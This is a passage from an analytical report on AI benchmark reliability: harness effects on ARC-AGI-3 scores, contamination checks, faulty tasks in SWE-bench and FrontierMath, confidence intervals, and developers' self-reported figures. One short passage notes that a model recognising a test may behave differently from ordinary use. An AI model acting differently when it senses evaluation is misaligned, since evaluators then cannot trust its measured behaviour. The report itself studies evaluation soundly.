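Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web did so in its launch coverage and later explained the mistake. Astra had the Adapter, while Sol had the Standard harness, so the comparison mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory.

Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% are more comparable because both come from the Standard harness and the semi-private games, and they still differ by 55 points. The remaining 37 points between 62.7% and 99.9% come from changing Astra's harness, since its effort setting made little difference. These results don't show how many points the Adapter would have added to Sol's score. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's 38.3%, but it comes from the public games.

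The Standard comparison may still favour Astra slightly because of its budget. All twelve Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, which would have covered only 38% of the cost of the best Standard run. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* had announced a hard cost limit for each game after an earlier model exceeded $10,000. If ARC Prize enforced the limit for Sol and relaxed it for Astra, the difference in budget explains part of the gap.

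ARC Prize also announced there, just after Opus 4.8 set a record with 1.5%, that it had rewritten the default prompt to invite models to carry information forward. The change came before Sol's 7.8%, so it shouldn't affect the comparison with Astra. It does make comparisons with the March scores, all 0.5% or less, harder to interpret.

### Whose harness produced the 99.9%

ARC Prize defines the Adapter as one of its two test conditions and runs ARC-AGI-3 evaluations from its own open-source code. The Next Web calls the Adapter OpenAI's, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes it as "OpenAI's custom" harness, but both descriptions are mostly wrong. OpenAI designed the memory features, but it also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and The Next Web acknowledges that any developer can use them.

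OpenAI influenced the test, as press accounts say. ARC Prize began to report Adapter results after OpenAI had publicly criticised the official harness. François Chollet, one of ARC Prize's founders, said there had been "a lot of back and forth" with OpenAI about how to test its models, according to The Decoder. The code is open, so outsiders can check the settings, but neither they nor ARC Prize can see the private reasoning that the Adapter preserves from one of Astra's moves to the next.

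When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it promised to report both conditions and label them clearly. But its *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't label the harness. The 99.95% for GPT-6 must be an Adapter score, since Astra never scored above 62.7% with the Standard harness. The older scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Opus 5 are Standard ones. Comparing GPT-6 with the older models in this column therefore repeats the mistake in the launch coverage.

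The table doesn't show which harness the later models used. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. These are probably Adapter scores, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states only that results use one harness or the other. It is even less clear which harness Claude Sonnet 5.5 used to score 72.44%. That is more than twice Opus 5's score, and the difference could come from a better model, a different harness or both.

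### A common interface, or the system people use

ARC Prize uses a minimal common interface mainly because a clever harness can contain much of the solution. As an extreme example, it released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Researchers hired for *ARC-AGI-3* built more general harnesses after seeing three public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't help with unseen games, but tr87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had seen, so the harness did help with at least one new game.

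In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reports that score for Opus 5 on 25 games, the same number as in the public set. Its harness kept a log of every board and let the model search files and run code, and Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts. The company contrasts the result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, but the official score comes from different games as well as a different harness.

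Bedi (2026) went further in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* and let models learn from one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Sharing manuals is a sensible way to get work done, but the score no longer measures how a newcomer copes with an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's human testers had no manuals, and the organisation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

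A common interface can put some models at a disadvantage even though it is the same for all of them. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so deleting it probably hurts them more than it would hurt a model trained to put everything important in its replies. The Decoder also describes a dispute about whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, Sol was at a disadvantage against Opus 5 even with the supposedly neutral harness.

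OpenAI wants evaluators to use the same settings as its products. This suits the company, but it is also good advice for prospective buyers. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. The objection seems too strong, because customers can switch on the same features.

The Adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer with respect to memory. The people in ARC Prize's study could remember why they had made their last move, and a study that wiped their memory after every action would be a strange measure of human ability.

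Chollet's position, as The Decoder reports it, resolves much of the dispute. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Companies will then use different settings, which he calls "a potential parity issue". He thinks this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

### Google DeepMind's argument for testing whole systems

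Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest. Even if a tester could separate them, testing the model alone wouldn't show how the system performs in use. The boundary between the model and the surrounding software also changes over time. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, outsiders first added step-by-step reasoning to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

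The drawback, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness. This is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory becomes a test of its ability to search.

The calculator analogy fits some harnesses better than others. It works well for Strands Agents' scripts, and for separate runs in which ARC Prize let Astra write programs such as a maze solver. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers couldn't run code. Retained reasoning is much less like a calculator, because people normally remember their own thoughts. Compaction is somewhere in between, because people also forget details and remember the general idea, but they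 don't get a written summary.

Even the Standard harness doesn't quite match the human conditions, because ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad. Astra used its notes well and invented a compact shorthand for them. One entry recorded the turn, Astra's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. The 62.7% score therefore partly measures how well Astra takes notes, a useful skill that the people in the study had no way to use. Giving future participants pencil and paper would be a simple improvement.

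### What to publish with a score

Readers can't interpret 62.7% or 99.9% without knowing the conditions, and the cases above show which ones matter.

| Condition to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version and effort setting | Astra's Standard scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Set of tasks | Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones |
| What the model keeps between steps, and how the harness shortens it | Two settings nearly tripled Sol's score |
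| What it keeps from earlier attempts or other models | Gemini 3.7 Flash had GPT-5.6's manuals |
| Tools | A model with code can search for a solution by program |
| Who built the harness, and what they knew about the test | A harness can contain the answers |
| Version of the harness and its prompt | ARC Prize has changed its default prompt |
| Limits on actions, time and cost | Astra's runs exceeded the usual budget |
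| Number of runs, and how the tester chose the published one | 99.9% is the best of six Adapter runs |

Astra's lower score, 62.7%, came from one run at maximum effort on 55 semi-private games. Astra had its own visible notes and no added tools, and the run cost $26,098. This score is useful for comparing models if the others were tested under the same conditions. A report of the higher score should include the same details and state that Astra had retained reasoning and compaction. The higher score is more useful to a customer who plans to turn those features on.

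A tester who introduces a new harness should also run an older model with it. If ARC Prize had tested Sol, the previous model, with the Adapter on the semi-private games, it would be much clearer how much of an improvement Astra's 99.9% was.

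## Whether the test can be repeated

A tester can repeat a test by running it again or by using new tasks of the same kind, and another team can try to get the same result. ARC Prize ran each of Astra's twelve configurations only once on ARC-AGI-3, so nobody knows how much the scores would change on a rerun.

Rerunning the test on Heron, the invented rail planner, would show how much luck affects its score. If it finds the cheapest ticket for 91 of the 100 journeys on Monday and 82 on Tuesday, neither score is very reliable. If a second team ran the test with the same journeys, it would find out whether the score depended on something the company did but didn't write down. Testing new journeys matters most for a claim about ability, because a planner that works only for the 100 journeys in the test would be of little use.

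The passengers' association changed both the team running the test and the journeys. Heron's score may therefore have dropped from 91% to 79% because the association set it up badly, because the new journeys were harder, or because Heron had seen the old ones in training. If the association had also tested Heron on the company's journeys and got about 91%, it could have ruled out the first explanation.

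The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, made this kind of check on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 to validate its own setup. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported those scores accurately, but it doesn't show that the benchmark itself was sound. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

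### ARC-AGI-3's public and private games

ARC-AGI-3 has two held-out sets, and they offer different amounts of protection.

| Set | Games | Use | Who can see the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing what the benchmark is like | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Scoring commercial models | ARC Prize, and developers' servers during a test |
| Fully private | 55 | The official competition | ARC Prize and a very small number of partners |

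Developers can train on the public games or write the solutions into a harness. The semi-private games prevent this as long as they stay secret. But ARC Prize tests models through the developers' own interfaces, so a company could keep the pictures of the boards and train its next model on them, either deliberately or because it reuses its records without noticing what is in them. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the risk small, but it grows with every model tested, and outsiders can't see the companies' records.

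The fully private games avoid this risk only because ARC Prize doesn't send them to the companies. They can't easily be used to check Astra's score of 99.9%, which was on the semi-private games. ARC Prize could release a few fully private games for each important test and retire them afterwards.

Secrecy also doesn't help much if the private tasks closely resemble the public ones. A developer can get a model to invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore gave the private games of ARC-AGI-3 mostly different mechanics from the public ones. It also included more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

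ARC-AGI-3's public and private sets differ by design, which has the disadvantage of making contamination harder to detect. A model that scores much higher on public tasks than on private ones has often seen the public ones before, but in ARC-AGI-3 the gap could also come from the difference between the sets. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the public games therefore doesn't show that it had seen them before.

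### How testers detect contamination

The comparison works better when the two sets are equally hard. It can be tried on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, because OpenAI commissioned much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned and can see them and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

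GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped the model. But this comparison could have detected only a large effect. With 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about −5 to +25 points.

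A model's reasoning can also show that it has seen a benchmark. ARC Prize's earlier puzzles represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the right colour names in its reasoning even though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that such puzzles were common in Gemini's training data. The colour names don't show that Gemini had seen the particular puzzles in the test.

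OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more direct method. Each task in SWE-bench Verified is a real problem from an open-source project, and the project's own fix is the reference answer. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a task's description, reference answer and tests, then allowed it 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the most serious cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself.

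GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced a reference answer or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. OpenAI gave examples without counting the affected tasks. A model that reproduced nothing may also have seen a task, because GPT-5, which questioned the models, may not have found the right question.

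Success on an almost impossible task is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting with that name at about version 4.1.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. Rerunning the test would then reproduce that behaviour, while a small change to the prompt that kept the model from recognising the test might produce a different result.

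### Faulty tasks in three benchmarks

New tasks and careful reruns don't help if the scoring is wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI found serious faults in three of the benchmarks that developers cite most.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed for faults | Faulty tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, after an automated filter | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
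| FrontierMath | All four tiers, 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. For the February 2026 audit, it ran its o3 model 64 times and picked the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

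They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Most often, the tests were too strict. One task's tests reject any solution that doesn't contain a function called "get_annotation", although the description never mentions that name. In another task, the description covers one mathematical bug, but the tests also cover two others. Such faults would give a large advantage to a model that had seen the original repair in training.

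The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 did not reliably solve. If all the others are sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, which is enough to distort comparisons between the best models. If the faulty tasks were all impossible without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get without it would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The audit also probably missed tasks whose tests were too lenient, since o3 would have passed those.

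OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken. The two reviews' judgments overlapped in 74% of the cases in the categories the agents had flagged.

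The two reviews weren't fully independent. The engineers formed a first opinion by themselves, but could then use the automated analysis before settling on a label. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

The faults also make a score of 80.3% look suspicious. It means about 587 passes, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken ones. Some of these probably came from tests that check too little and accept unfinished work, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others may have come from lucky guesses or contamination.

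Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people review them and released a corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems changed and 12 removed, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 alone, it changed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

The models' scores rose while their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Comparisons between models were therefore fairly reliable, but claims about the share of hard mathematics a model could solve were not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the new version showed "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Part of that increase must be a correction, because fixing the answer key doesn't improve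 an existing model's mathematical ability.

No outside team appears to have repeated any of these audits. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of the two programming benchmarks, because its models compete on them, but anyone can inspect the public tasks and check whether OpenAI was right. FrontierMath is harder to check because Epoch has published only 12 of its 338 problems, though keeping the rest private also protects the benchmark against contamination.

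Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, say that publishing a benchmark's tasks makes it less valid, while publishing its procedures makes it more valid. They recommend keeping live tasks secret and opening the procedures to scrutiny. That seems right, but published procedures alone wouldn't have revealed a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Epoch could let a few outside mathematicians check a random sample of private problems under a confidentiality agreement.

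### How precise a score is

A score from sound, uncontaminated tasks is still uncertain, because another selection of tasks would have given a slightly different one. The usual measure of this is the standard error of a proportion:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Heron solved 91 of 100 tasks, so the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 85% to 97%.

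This simple interval doesn't work for scores close to 100%. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. If Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected set, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the interval would run from 93% to 102%, but a score can't exceed 100%.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It includes every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, and calculates the expected error separately for each rate:

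interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 42/43 and n = 43, this gives (1.0214 ± 0.0634) ÷ 1.0893, or about 88% to 99.6%. The system's true failure rate on problems of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about one in eight.

The number of problems behind the score is also uncertain. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 private ones. If Astra missed one of those, its score was 97.6%, which also rounds to 98%, and the interval runs from about 87% to 99.6%. The difference is small, but a developer could remove the doubt by reporting the number of problems with the percentage.

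These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose Heron's 100 journeys consist of five from each of 20 stations. If Heron misunderstands one station's fares, it will probably get several of its journeys wrong. The journeys then contain less information than 100 unrelated ones:

effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tasks in each cluster, and r is how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, from 0 to 1. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 100 journeys give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.9 points to 5. The same problem affects SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, and ARC-AGI-3, where a player who misunderstands a game is likely to fail several of its levels.

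Comparing two systems can be more precise than measuring either one, if both take the same tasks. Suppose a rival finds 83 of the 100 tickets, eight fewer than Heron. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives an interval of about −1 to 17 points for the difference, so the lead could be luck. But if both systems got the same result on 90 journeys and Heron won nine of the other ten, a *paired comparison* gives an interval of about 2 to 14 points. If their results had differed on 26 journeys and Heron had won 17 of those, the lead would still be eight points, but it could easily be luck. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the tester publishes the result for every task.

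Small leads on small benchmarks are especially suspect. GPT-5 Pro once set a record of 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported the record but said the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Repeating a test reduces the error due to luck in each run, but not the error due to the choice of test items. If Heron always gets 80 of the 100 journeys right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20, its score will average 90%, but luck will move it by about 2.2 points from run to run. Averaging four runs halves that to 1.1. The choice of journeys adds about two points of uncertainty, which rerunning the same journeys can't remove. The total standard error therefore falls only from 3 points to 2.3. After a few runs, the money is usually better spent on adding journeys.

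### Attempts and budgets on FrontierMath Erdős

Averaging several runs is different from counting a task as solved if any run succeeds. A system with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A developer who can pay for many attempts can therefore announce a success that customers would rarely see.

This is a common problem with claims about new mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", which leaves the success rate unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure it in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems of the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming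 language whose proofs a computer can check.

The rules allowed one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra many more attempts, usually with a larger budget.

| | Official run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
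| Attempts at each conjecture | One | Up to six |
| Limit for each attempt | $300 | Varied |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |

Both numbers are true, but only the first is a benchmark score, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states repeatedly. If somebody announced "five famous problems solved" without the other column, readers would not know that 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures had failed. The extra attempts also cost more per solved conjecture, at over $44,000 compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

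A mistake in the official run shows why the budget has to be fixed beforehand. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the software used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost up to $572. In one that cost $405, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in about 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. If they had chosen the limit after seeing the results, they could easily have picked $500 and reported three solutions.

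Their correction isn't perfect, as they acknowledge. Astra had a tool for checking how much money it had left, and at the true $300 limit the tool still showed about $140. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown that the money was running out.

The official run is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. Its interval runs from about 1% to 10%, and for a model that solved none it runs from 0% to about 5%. If two equally good models disagree on two problems, one of them will win both half the time. (The interval may even be too narrow, since seven of the conjectures concern the same kind of set of numbers, and one new idea might solve them all.)

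The repeated attempts are more convincing evidence about particular problems. Astra solved one of its two official problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the solutions to each, so Astra wasn't just reproducing one lucky proof. It solved two of the other conjectures in only one of three attempts each. The rival models had only one attempt each, so nobody knows how they would have done with the same extra money.

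Choosing open problems also guards against contamination, because a model can't have learned a proof that didn't exist when it was trained. This protection weakens quickly as the problems are solved. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All the models tested so far have published training cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier. For models with later cutoffs, Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This is fair, but it relies on developers to state the cutoff correctly, and a smaller set of problems makes the scores less precise.

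### The record another team needs

To rerun a test, a team needs the details that readers need to interpret the score, such as the model version, settings, tools and limits. It also needs at least the following.

- The date of the test and the version of the task set, with a list of any tasks the tester left out. A FrontierMath score from May 2026 isn't comparable with one from July.
- The full code and prompts of the harness, with the versions of any other software it uses.
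- The hardware. In Epoch AI's main FrontierMath test, a model's submitted program has 30 seconds to produce its answer on an ordinary computer, so a faster machine might turn a failure into a pass.
- The number of attempts and the rule for stopping, both fixed before the test, and what the tester did about crashes.
- The answer key or marking tests, and the version of any AI model used as a marker.
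- The result and cost of every attempt at every task, including the failures.

For private tasks, the tester can give the sensitive items to a trusted second team instead of publishing them.

Epoch has published most of what other teams need to repeat its test on the Erdős problems, including the 68 statements in Lean and the code for running the models. But it tested a pre-release version of Astra, which other teams probably can't use. If the public version gives them a different result, they won't know whether the cause is chance or changes OpenAI made before the release. Developers could prevent this by keeping each tested version available to outside evaluators for a year or so.

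## What developers' own figures are worth

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, and even on public tests the developer's result is often the first to appear. Readers then have to decide how far to trust the developer's own figures. There are good reasons to take these figures seriously, but it is just as important to check the caveats in their footnotes.

### The case for self-reports

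A developer has early access to the model, experience in running it, and the money for large tests. Outside testers often lack these advantages, so their scores can be too low.

Epoch AI showed how this happens when it ran several openly available models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The same model scored differently depending on which company hosted it. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. In one case the effort setting never reached the host, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model did equally well at all three levels. These faults had a greater effect on newer models, whose scores people most want to know.

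The choice of interface also affects scores. The developer MiniMax reports that its model gained 23 percentage points on tau-bench, where a model serves a simulated customer, when it used the company's own interface instead of the standard one. Formatting errors can also lower scores. In Epoch AI's runs, three older models scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't write their answers in the required form. A developer would probably have noticed and fixed this before publishing.

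Ordinary customers can't run some tests. OpenAI measured Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench with the production safeguards off, and these customers couldn't reproduce it because the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

### What the developer decides

The same control lets a developer choose the tests, the settings, which attempts count and which rival scores to show alongside its own. A single table can involve many of these choices, as the footnotes to OpenAI's announcement of Astra show.

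On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models, which it says had little impact. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra additional instructions about writing clean code, similar to those in its coding product. OpenAI says it didn't optimise the instructions for the test, but Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by only 0.9 points on the extended version, so even a slight benefit from them could account for the lead. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models itself and used Claude Opus 5 whenever Fable 5.1 refused a question, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 is partly based on Opus 5's answers.

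OpenAI disclosed all of this, and some of its choices helped its rivals. For ExploitGym, it tested Mythos in place of Fable. Mythos is a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, so it presumably refused less often. OpenAI also published results where Astra lost, such as its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam against 65.0% for Fable 5.1.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some companies have compared their new models with outdated scores for competitors' models. Even if every score is accurate, the comparison makes the new model look better than it is.

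### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA

Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own to find out whether developers overstate their results. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
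| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch calculated how large the difference was relative to the uncertainty in its own score:

z = (published score − Epoch's score) ÷ Epoch's standard error

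For GPT-5 this is (85.7 − 84.5) ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be statistically significant, and all eight were between −1 and 1. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA, but the test would have missed small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a published score had to be about four to six points off before the difference was statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores published by developers, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Chance alone would produce at least six out of seven about one time in 16, so this is at most weak evidence that developers' scores are slightly too high. Comparing results question by question could detect smaller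 differences, because both sides used the same 198 questions, but Epoch would need the developers' individual answers.

Developers also have few ways to influence a GPQA score through how they run the test, because the model just reads a question and picks one of four answers. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to repair software, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone could change scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Agreement between developers' GPQA scores and Epoch's is therefore little evidence that self-reported scores on tests like SWE-bench Verified are reliable. It also doesn't show that the models have the ability GPQA is meant to measure. The questions are public, and if a model had seen them in training, both the developer's score and Epoch's would be too high.

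Even on GPQA, one result outside the sample was an exception. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch believes the settings differed, but it couldn't identify the cause because those who publish scores often don't disclose their prompts and other settings.

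### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A larger gap appeared on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% at the time, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release, Epoch AI published its own result for o3 of about 10%.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, gives two reasons the scores may differ. FrontierMath had changed between tests and contained a different number of problems, and OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3. The second reason is well supported, since OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model to be cheaper to run and more generally useful.

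OpenAI may also have used far more computing power on the December run. ARC Prize found that the preview of o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with limits on computing and 88% without them. Most people remembered only o3's 25% on FrontierMath, but OpenAI's announcement had also included a second score, of 10% or less, which fits Epoch's result well.

The dispute became more heated because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know. Epoch AI says its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of 50 problems with solutions hidden from OpenAI, which Epoch was still finalising in January 2025, a month after OpenAI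 published its score.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The simplest explanation for the gap is that OpenAI measured 25% with a model and settings that customers never got. Its access to the problems is a weak explanation, because the o3 that scored 10% came from the same company with the same access.

### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, examined this practice at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It reported that a few companies could test several variants privately and choose which result to make public, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

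Suppose the maker of Heron, the invented rail planner, builds 27 equally good variants and tests each on its own set of 100 journeys. The standard error of each score is about 2.9 points, and the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors too high. The company could therefore announce a score almost six points above Heron's real ability without changing any answers.

The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the analysis. They said that they invited all developers to submit models for testing, and that it wasn't unfair to one developer if another chose to submit more. This answers the complaint about unequal treatment better than the one about selection, because scores are still too high when every developer can pick its luckiest result. New votes after a release would gradually correct the score, but only if the company released the variant it had tested.

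BusinessGhana reported in April 2025 that Meta had admitted promoting scores from a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it gave developers. Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that it had "fudged" them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

### The five revisions after Astra's launch

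Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra. OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down and reposted it later that afternoon with different results on five benchmarks. The last column comes from a copy of the page dated 5 September.

| Benchmark | Model | First version | Republished version | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
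| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

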